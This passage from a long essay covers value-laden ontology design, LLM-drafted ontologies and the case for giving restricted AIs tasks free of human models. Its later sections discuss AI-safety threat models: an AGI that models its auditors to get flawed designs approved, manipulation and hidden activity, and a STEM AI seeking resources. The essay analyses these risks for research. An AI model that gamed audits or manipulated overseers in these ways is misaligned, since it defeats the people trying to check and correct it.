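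From such cases Ludwig builds an argument against the value-free ideal, the view that moral and social values should play no part in evaluating scientific claims:

1. The truth of scientific statements depends on ontological choices.
2. Ontological choices depend on values other than the pursuit of knowledge.
3. So the truth of scientific statements depends on such values.
4. If it does, we should reject the value-free ideal.

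Someone who thinks nature has exactly one correct set of species will reject the first premise. Ludwig accepts this but replies that few philosophers are such strong realists about biology.

A better objection accepts that there are several good classifications. Two zoologists with opposite views on conservation can agree that the tigers form one interbreeding population and two distinguishable groups. If one then says there is "one species" and the other says "two", they mean different things by "species", and each is right in their own sense. Their values affected which statement they made, but not whether it was true. The third step of the argument therefore rests on a confusion between a sentence, whose meaning people choose, and the claim it expresses once they have chosen.

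Ludwig considers a related suggestion, that scientists could report their results for each definition and leave the choice open. He replies that they often have to choose before they start, because they need criteria to know what data to collect. For example, studies of domestic violence that took white middle-class households as the model failed to collect data on what other women experienced, and later reanalysis can't supply that data. This is a good reply to the suggestion, but it shows only that values influence which facts people find out, and so doesn't support the stronger claim about truth.

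Brown, in *For Values in Science*, reports a near consensus against the value-free ideal among philosophers who study science and values, though defences still appear. The outcome of that debate matters less for engineered ontologies, because the designers' values enter the result even if values affect only the choice of terms. An ontology fixes the meaning of "species" for everyone who uses it, and a person who searches a database of endangered species may never learn which concept its designers chose.

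### Ontologies drafted by language models

Language models can now write an ontology from a list of competency questions in minutes, which makes it easy to collect many ontologies of one domain. In *Ontology Generation using Large Language Models*, Lippolis, Saeedizade and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4, o1-preview and Llama 3.1 on 100 competency questions from ten ontologies, along with 29 short accounts of what users wanted. With the better of two prompting methods, o1-preview significantly outperformed novices, who were master's students in computer science with no earlier experience of ontology design.

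The test was fairly easy to pass. Lippolis and colleagues count a question as modelled if the ontology has the classes and relations needed to write a query for it, even if it arranges them badly. *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models for Domain-Specific Ontology Generation* (2025) uses essentially the same standard. The "is on ventilator" field and the full account of treatments would both meet that standard for the question "Which patients are on a ventilator?"

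Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) set a stricter test in *CQ4OE*. They took six published ontologies, on subjects such as wine, African wildlife and water supply, and identified the terms and axioms used to answer each of 118 questions. Nine models then wrote ontologies from the questions alone. The scores below combine the share of a draft that matched the original with the share of the original that the draft recovered.

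| Part of the ontology | Average score |
|---|---|
| classes | 59.7% |
| relations and attributes | 31.8% |
| axioms | 15.0% |
| hierarchy, including what it implies | 16.7% |

Part of the shortfall comes from naming. In a simpler task, models only had to list terms. Their scores for relations and attributes were 30.0% when the labels had to match exactly and 63.3% when a similar meaning was enough. But when Li and colleagues counted only axioms whose terms corresponded, the score rose no higher than 35.3%. In the water ontology, a water meter is a kind of meter, which is a kind of sensor, which is a kind of device. The drafts often had the right classes but missed this chain.

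On average, a draft contained every axiom on the list for only 2.1% of the questions. The drafts may have been able to answer more questions than that, because Li and colleagues kept an axiom on the list if the *original* ontology could not answer the question without it, and a different ontology might answer it using different axioms. For "Which plants eat animals?", the original has a class of carnivorous plants. A draft without that class, but with plants, animals and the relation "eats", could still find the answer in a database of particular plants. Simsion had criticized earlier studies for assuming a single right answer, and this benchmark has the same limitation, so it measures agreement with one team's choices better than it measures quality.

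Results depended more on the subject than on the model. On the simpler task, the nine models' averages ranged from 59.1% to 66.5%, while the averages for the six subjects ranged from 48.0% for wine to 90.5% for African wildlife. One possible explanation is that everyone would choose much the same classes for some subjects, such as animals and what they eat. Another is that the models had seen the wildlife ontology in training, since all six ontologies are public. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because the wine ontology, a well-known teaching example, had the lowest score.

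None of these studies shows how much one model's output varies when it gets the same questions twice. Li and colleagues ran each combination of model, ontology and prompting method once, with a setting that minimizes randomness. Lippolis and colleagues warn that the quality of results varies, but quality can vary while the choice of classes stays the same. The nine models came from only three families (DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma), so stronger models may do better.

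The studies also don't trace whose conventions the drafts follow. Some conventions clearly come from the prompt. In the method that did best for Lippolis and colleagues, the prompt includes ready-made design patterns from a public collection and instructions to add labels, comments and inverse relations, so the drafts will tend to resemble the work of the people who wrote those patterns. The other conventions presumably come from ontologies and other text in the training data. If so, agreement among nine models would be weak evidence that a domain determines its classes, because the models may have learned from the same few ontologies.

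### An experiment nobody seems to have run

For business data, the evidence shows that designers have considerable freedom. Experienced people given one page of requirements produced workable models that differed in structure as well as in names. For scientific subjects, the evidence is mostly argument and example. Species concepts show that the facts can support more than one good classification, but not how often this happens.

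The evidence is weakest on whether the task itself affects the ontology. Simsion varied the modeller, Keet's experiment varied the starting point, and Li and colleagues varied the language model and the prompt. The COVID-19 ontologies differed in purpose, but also in team and often in country. A direct test would give experienced builders the same account of a hospital ward, for example, and ask half of them for a billing ontology and the other half for a diagnosis ontology. It would then check whether the ontologies differ more between the two groups than within them. Simsion's results suggest that the test would need many participants, because the differences within each group would be large.

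Until someone runs such a test, inferring the designers' purpose from a finished ontology is risky. A general class where a specific one would do may be there because the designers planned for many uses, or only because one of them liked general classes.

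## Writing tasks for a restricted AI without describing people

An expert who reads a finished ontology can easily be wrong about why its designers built it, and an AI that sees only a task written in that ontology might learn even less about the designers. Some AI safety researchers would welcome this, because they want to give technical work to a restricted AI that knows too little about people to deceive or manipulate them easily. To keep the AI ignorant of people, the researchers have to state its tasks without describing people.

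### The argument for avoiding human models

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, 2019) discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that could do most kinds of intellectual work. Much of the research on making AGI safe relies on human models, because the system is supposed to learn what people want from what they say, do or approve of. Kumar and Garrabrant see several dangers in this and ask for more practical work on systems that don't model people.

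Their main argument is about audits. Suppose engineers want an AGI to design a mass transit system for a new city. To audit it, they first run it on data about an invented city, then about stranger ones. The designs look reasonable, and the system supports them with arguments and metrics. People can judge these designs only by how good they look, so a system that knows what people find convincing could pass with a bad design that looks good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare such a system to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests instead of the material.

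Some made-up numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose half of a system's designs are good, and the engineers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. The chance that an approved design is good is then

$$
\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 90\% .
$$

If the system models the engineers well enough to get 80% of its bad designs approved, the chance that an approved design is good falls to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or about 53%. The engineers are as careful as before, but their approval is now almost no evidence that a design is good.

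Avoiding human models reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Engineers who reject a flawed design, adjust the system and try again gradually select for flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker because it acts only when the engineers revise the system. A system with a human model could aim for approval the whole time it runs.

Programming mistakes are another concern. If someone accidentally reverses the sign of an AGI's goal, the result is probably less terrible when the goal is solving puzzles than when it is satisfying human preferences. A good model of human psychology also makes it easier to break into secure computers, hide activity and manipulate people. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might even be able to suffer.

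Kumar and Garrabrant don't regard these arguments as decisive, and they list some difficulties. They write that even seemingly independent tasks "leak at least a little information about their origins in ...". Puzzles contain some information about whoever wrote them. The transit system is a much harder case, because its designer needs to know when passengers travel and how far they will walk. An AI without human models probably couldn't design it, even though this example best explains why someone might want such an AI.

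### STEM AI

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a version of the idea called STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in these fields. They would also inspect its internal workings with transparency tools to check that its reasoning didn't cover anything else.

Hubinger hoped that such a model would be much less able to trick people, but also saw weaknesses. A model that considers only its own field could still build another model that considers the world outside. If training went far enough, the best-performing STEM AIs would probably have goals that conflict with people's, so the plan depends on training not going that far. A STEM AI might bring huge benefits through work on protein folding and nanotechnology, but it couldn't help align other AIs with human values, because that work is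 about people. It might even make things worse if its inventions made advanced AI easier to build but no safer.

The plan also assumes that useful problems come in abstract form. Few do, so somebody has to translate them.

### One task in four stages

An electrolyte is the material, usually a liquid, through which ions move between a battery's electrodes. Most lithium-ion batteries use a flammable one, so a manufacturer might well ask for a less flammable one. The figures in this example are illustrative.

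| Stage | The task |
|---|---|
| 1 | Find a better, safer battery electrolyte |
| 2 | Find an electrolyte that lets a battery charge faster and hold more energy, and that is less likely to catch fire |
| 3 | Find a liquid with high conductivity, a wide voltage window and a high flash point |
| 4 | Find a liquid that conducts at least 10 millisiemens per centimetre at 25 °C, stays stable from 0 to 4.8 volts against lithium metal, and has a flash point of at least 100 °C |

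The voltage window is the range of voltages over which the liquid doesn't break down, and the flash point is the lowest temperature at which its vapour can catch fire in air. Stage 2 depends on asking the manufacturer what "better" means. A company that stores power for the electricity grid might have asked for low cost and a long life instead. Stage 3 replaces these wishes with physical properties, much as someone might replace a role in ChEBI with a mechanism. In symbols, stage 4 asks for an x such that

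$$
\sigma(x, 25\,^\circ\text{C}) \ge 10\ \text{mS/cm} \;\land\; \text{stable}(x, 0\ \text{V}, 4.8\ \text{V}) \;\land\; \text{flash}(x) \ge 100\,^\circ\text{C} .
$$

Although no term in this formula mentions people, 25 °C is roughly the temperature of a warm room, and engineers test batteries at that temperature because people use them in such conditions. For a probe on Saturn's moon Titan, they would test near −180 °C. The task includes the flash point because fires injure people and destroy their property. Converting 25 °C to 298.15 kelvins would not change the chemistry, but the number would look arbitrary to anyone who hasn't heard of the Celsius scale.

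The specification also loses some of the meaning of "safer". A liquid could meet all three thresholds and still be poisonous. The manufacturer could add a limit on toxicity, but toxicologists often measure toxicity by the dose that kills half of a group of rats, so the limit would bring mammals into the task. Kumar and Garrabrant warn that explicit specifications usually leave out something people care about, and here the obvious fix conflicts with the reason for writing the specification.

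The manufacturer could instead ask for many candidates and test them for toxicity separately. That seems better because the test would also be an independent audit in Kumar and Garrabrant's sense, since the system couldn't have tailored its candidates to a test it had no information about. The approach works only if someone remembers to run the test.

The task could also omit the thresholds of 25 °C and 100 °C. If the system reported how conductivity, stability and flash point trade off against one another over a wide range of temperatures, people could choose a liquid from its results. The task would still include flash point and leave out colour.

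### Checking the terms with OntoClean

A manufacturer with a long task description would want a more systematic way to find the human terms. In 2000, Guarino and Christopher Welty introduced OntoClean, a method for checking hierarchies of classes. The builder gives each class a few formal labels and then looks for links that the labels rule out. The method shows builders what follows from the labels they choose, but Guarino and Welty (2004) stress in *An Overview of OntoClean* that it doesn't determine which labels are correct.

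Two of the labels are useful here, and Guarino and Welty (2000), in *A Formal Ontology of Properties*, define both in logic. With □ for "necessarily", a class φ is rigid if

$$
\forall x\,\bigl(\varphi(x) \rightarrow \Box\,\varphi(x)\bigr)
$$

and anti-rigid if

$$
\forall x\,\bigl(\varphi(x) \rightarrow \neg\Box\,\varphi(x)\bigr) .
$$

A person can't stop being a person and still exist, so "person" is rigid. "Student" is anti-rigid, because every student could exist without being a student. "Hospital patient" is also anti-rigid, even if someone spends a whole life in hospital, because the definition is about what could happen.

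The other label is external dependence. A class φ is externally dependent on a class ψ if

$$
\forall x\,\Box\bigl(\varphi(x) \rightarrow \exists y\,(\psi(y) \land \neg P(y,x) \land \neg C(y,x))\bigr),
$$

where P(y, x) means that y is part of x, and C(y, x) that x is made of y. Nobody can be a parent without a child, so "parent" depends on "child". A person needs a heart, but that doesn't count, because the heart is part of the person. In OntoClean, roles are anti-rigid and usually externally dependent.

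These labels restrict the hierarchy because an anti-rigid class can't contain a rigid one. "Apple" therefore can't come under "food", since an apple is necessarily an apple but might never be eaten and so never be food. Guarino and Welty suggest that people who make this link are probably using it to represent purpose. ChEBI's entry for haedoxan would break the same rule, because it classifies a plant compound as a kind of pesticide.

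The table sorts ten terms that might appear in a full version of the electrolyte task, which would include instructions for making and testing samples. The labels apply to particular atoms or to amounts of material with a fixed composition, and someone else could defend different labels.

| Term | Rigidity | What it depends on | Is it a role? |
|---|---|---|---|
| lithium atom | rigid | nothing external | no |
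| ethylene carbonate | rigid | nothing external | no |
| liquid | anti-rigid | nothing external | no |
| solvent | anti-rigid | a substance dissolved in it | yes |
| electrolyte | anti-rigid | electrodes | yes |
| impurity | anti-rigid | a substance someone wants | yes |
| waste | anti-rigid | someone who discards it | yes |
| candidate | anti-rigid | a search | yes |
| conducts at least 10 mS/cm at 25 °C | rigid | nothing external | no |
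| has a flash point of at least 100 °C | rigid | nothing external | no |

OntoClean flags "waste", "impurity" and "candidate", which all involve somebody's aims, but it also flags "solvent" and "electrolyte", which don't. The manufacturer therefore still has to ask what each role depends on. If a programmer replaces "waste" with "material in container 7", the new term no longer involves anyone's aims. It still gets the same labels, because it is also anti-rigid and depends on a container.

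The thresholds get the same labels as a lithium atom. A liquid with a fixed composition keeps its conductivity at 25 °C even while it is frozen, because the property concerns what it would do at that temperature. Replacing 25 °C with 400 °C wouldn't change the labels either. (If nobody has yet made a liquid that meets all three thresholds, the combined class has no actual members, and the formulas, applied only to what actually exists, count it as both rigid and anti-rigid.)

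OntoClean also examines only the terms an ontology contains, so it can't detect that toxicity is missing. Guarino and Welty designed it to find faulty links between classes, and neither gap is a defect for that purpose. If a manufacturer wants to hide human purposes from an AI, OntoClean is a good way to find roles, but it doesn't help with the selection of terms or with thresholds.

### Three claims about a vocabulary

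Whether those gaps matter depends on what the manufacturer is trying to prevent. Three claims are easy to run together:

- People chose the vocabulary for their own ends.
- The vocabulary's definitions mention people.
- A system that uses the vocabulary will form a human model.

The first claim is true of any engineered ontology, and so of the electrolyte task. Anyone can check the second by reading the definitions, including the comments. For example, ChEBI's definition of "herbicide" refers to people's purposes, while AlphaGeometry's predicates don't. The third is about a system, so its truth depends on how developers train the system and what information it gets besides the vocabulary.

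The first claim doesn't entail the third. People invented Go for enjoyment, but a program can learn to win by playing against itself, and enjoyment has no part in that. Garrabrant uses this example in *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021), a discussion with Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher. To get from the first claim to the third, one must also assume that the system's inputs contain information about people, that the system can extract it, and that doing so improves the system's results.

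The electrolyte task itself contains little information to extract. Suppose its author could have picked any multiple of 5 °C from −50 to 150 as the test temperature, and any multiple of 10 °C from 0 to 300 as the flash point. That gives 41 × 31 = 1,271 combinations, so the choice reveals at most about 10 bits, as much as ten yes-or-no answers. The choice of properties adds some more. But whether a liquid meets the thresholds doesn't depend on the author's reasons for choosing them, so guessing those reasons wouldn't help the system find a liquid that does.

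Training data is a greater worry. *Clever Hans in Chemistry* (Blevins and Quigley, 2025) reports a test of whether a program could tell who made a molecule from its structure alone. The data came from ChEMBL, a public database of molecules and their effects on proteins, with records linked to the original papers' authors. The test covered 1,815 authors with more than 30 publications and more than 600 molecules each. Molecules with the same core structure went either all into the training data or all into the test data, to keep near-copies out of the test. The program's first guess was one of the paper's authors 27% of the time, and its first five guesses included one 60% of the time. Guessing the most prolific authors would have succeeded less than 1% of the time, even with five guesses.

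Blevins and Quigley then trained a second program to predict whether a molecule acts on a given protein. It received only the name of the protein and the probability the first program had assigned to each author. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.652, while a program that received the molecule's structure scored 0.656. They conclude that models can predict a molecule's activity largely by inferring what chemists intended.

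This is good evidence that chemical data with no human terms in it still contains information about people, and that this information can be useful for a chemical task. It is weaker evidence that a program would extract the information unprompted, because the first program had the authors' names to learn from. The second program may also have relied partly on chemistry, because the author probabilities preserve a lot of it. When Blevins and Quigley tried to recover details of a molecule's structure from those probabilities, they typically scored about 0.9 on the same scale.

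Even if a program learns which laboratories favour which molecules, it models humans only in a limited sense. It represents how some people choose, but it wouldn't need to represent that they are people, and it would still be very far from knowing how to deceive one of them.

Researchers could get better evidence on the third claim by comparing models. They could train one model on published electrolytes and another on random mixtures scored by a physics simulation, then test whether they can extract information about laboratories from either. They could also vary the thresholds, using human temperatures for one model and random ones for the other. Blevins and Quigley recommend keeping each author's molecules entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. If a model's score falls sharply under this rule, the model was probably relying on who made the molecules. To find out whether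 a system's chemistry depends on an internal model of humans, researchers could remove the relevant information from inside the system and see whether its chemistry gets worse.

### Limiting what a model knows

A restricted AI also needs general abilities, which developers today mostly get by training on human text. Several groups have recently tried to remove chosen subjects from that text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes filtering out documents connected with biological threats, and Anthropic has trained pairs of models with and without text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In this work, none of the groups tried to remove knowledge of how people think.

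The closest work may be *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), an attempt to keep medicine out of language models while leaving biology in. Medicine is at least knowledge about people's bodies. Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens (words or pieces of words) rather than whole documents, as earlier work had. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did about as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents only reduced performance to that of an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computing power. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models did little better than chance, with no noticeable loss on questions about biology or other subjects.

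So developers can remove a subject with little effect on related subjects, at least in small models. Knowledge of people is harder to remove because it also appears in writing about other subjects. Even a paper on electrolytes includes reasons the work matters, criticism of a rival's method and thanks to funders. Models can also learn from small amounts of text. Rathi and Radford mention that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from fragments quoted in English documents. But they found that imperfect filtering can still work well if developers accept losing more harmless text.

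Filtering isn't always worth the effort. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports only marginal gains from removing text about AI systems when the developers were already adding text meant to encourage good behaviour.

Removing knowledge of people from a finished language model looks even worse. *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (2025) reports that disturbing 0.001% of a model's parameters significantly changed its theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, and also impaired its understanding of language. In *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026), researchers disabled the parts of 13 models most involved in theory of mind. This also affected the models' ability to keep track of objects and their states, which an AI that designs electrolytes needs, and had less effect on reasoning by analogy. But these models learned everything from human language, and a model that never learned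 about people might keep track of objects differently.

Kumar and Garrabrant suggested avoiding human data altogether, for example by training in computer-generated environments. The start-up Ineffable Intelligence may be moving in that direction for other reasons. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company wants to build superintelligence using the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs. Those methods can work without human examples. A superintelligence for general use would still have to learn about people at some point.

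Another approach is to let the AI keep its knowledge of people but remove its goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", which would estimate probabilities but have no goals and very little freedom to act. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announces a mathematical argument for the safety of such a system, by a team led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. If this approach works, nobody would have to disguise the electrolyte task. The manufacturer could ask for a liquid that won't hurt people, and the system could use everything it knows about people to estimate which liquids would hurt them.

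### What avoiding human models would cost

Shah objected to Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal in a comment on their post. An AI could behave in an enormous number of ways, and developers need information to pick out the behaviour they want, with each bit halving the possibilities. Shah argued that the most useful AIs will be those with the most information about what people want, and that an AI with that much information already understands people very well. Shah concluded that avoiding human models necessarily gives up a lot of performance.

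The argument is convincing for a personal assistant. It seems weaker for narrow technical tasks, because information about what people want isn't always information about people. Suppose one liquid in a million meets the three thresholds. By Shah's measure, the task then gives the system about 20 bits of information on what people want, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million, but all of those bits are about liquids. The task could specify exactly which liquids to look for without indicating that the system's users have skin that burns.

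This answer doesn't affect Shah's other objection, which is strategic. If human models make AI more useful, other developers will build AIs that have them. Research on avoiding human models then matters only if one developer gets far enough ahead to stop the others, or if the world agrees not to build the more useful systems. Shah thought such a lead unlikely and suspected that others were pessimistic about such an agreement.

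By the 2021 discussion, Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models had changed to oversight. Inspectors might one day be able to tell whether an AI is thinking about physics or people, but Garrabrant had little hope that they could tell whether it models people to help them or to manipulate them. A ban on all thoughts about people would therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulative ones. If that is right, a task language without human terms is useful even if the task still reveals a little about its author, because inspectors who found a detailed model of people would know that the AI didn't need one for the task.

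Shah agreed that some tasks encourage human modelling more than others, but at first argued that the task mattered much more than the source of the training feedback. Garrabrant pointed out that people who judge how an AI reasons, as well as its results, give it information about themselves. Shah accepted this for physics. Using an invented figure, Shah guessed that such feedback might give a physics system ten times as much information about people, but a sales or marketing system perhaps 1% more. For the electrolyte task, this suggests that the manufacturer should worry more about the chemists who grade the system's reasoning than about the words "flash point".

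Without that feedback, though, the system would have to discover how to reason on its own, and it might do so in ways that nobody understands. Garrabrant acknowledged that this was a different kind of risk from manipulation and wasn't sure which was greater. Garrabrant argued for more research because few people were working on the approach without human models and nobody yet had a plan likely to succeed.

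Shah thought the usual approach, with human oversight, was more than a hundred times as likely to work. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, had already shown that an AI could do some science without modelling people. But Shah thought an AI probably couldn't learn to reason well about science in general except from people. The mathematical results of 2026 came mostly from general models trained on human text, which fits that expectation.

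Shah thought a STEM AI would be less risky than the alternative while it was only somewhat more intelligent than people, but much more frightening beyond that. If it had goals, it might seek more resources, which would lead it to the people who control them. It could then learn about people quickly, however carefully someone had written its tasks. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on the approach forever.

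Despite these differences, Shah thought it worth steering AI towards work that needs little modelling of humans, such as physics and engineering, and away from sales and marketing. A search for electrolytes would qualify even if the task description included the word "safer".
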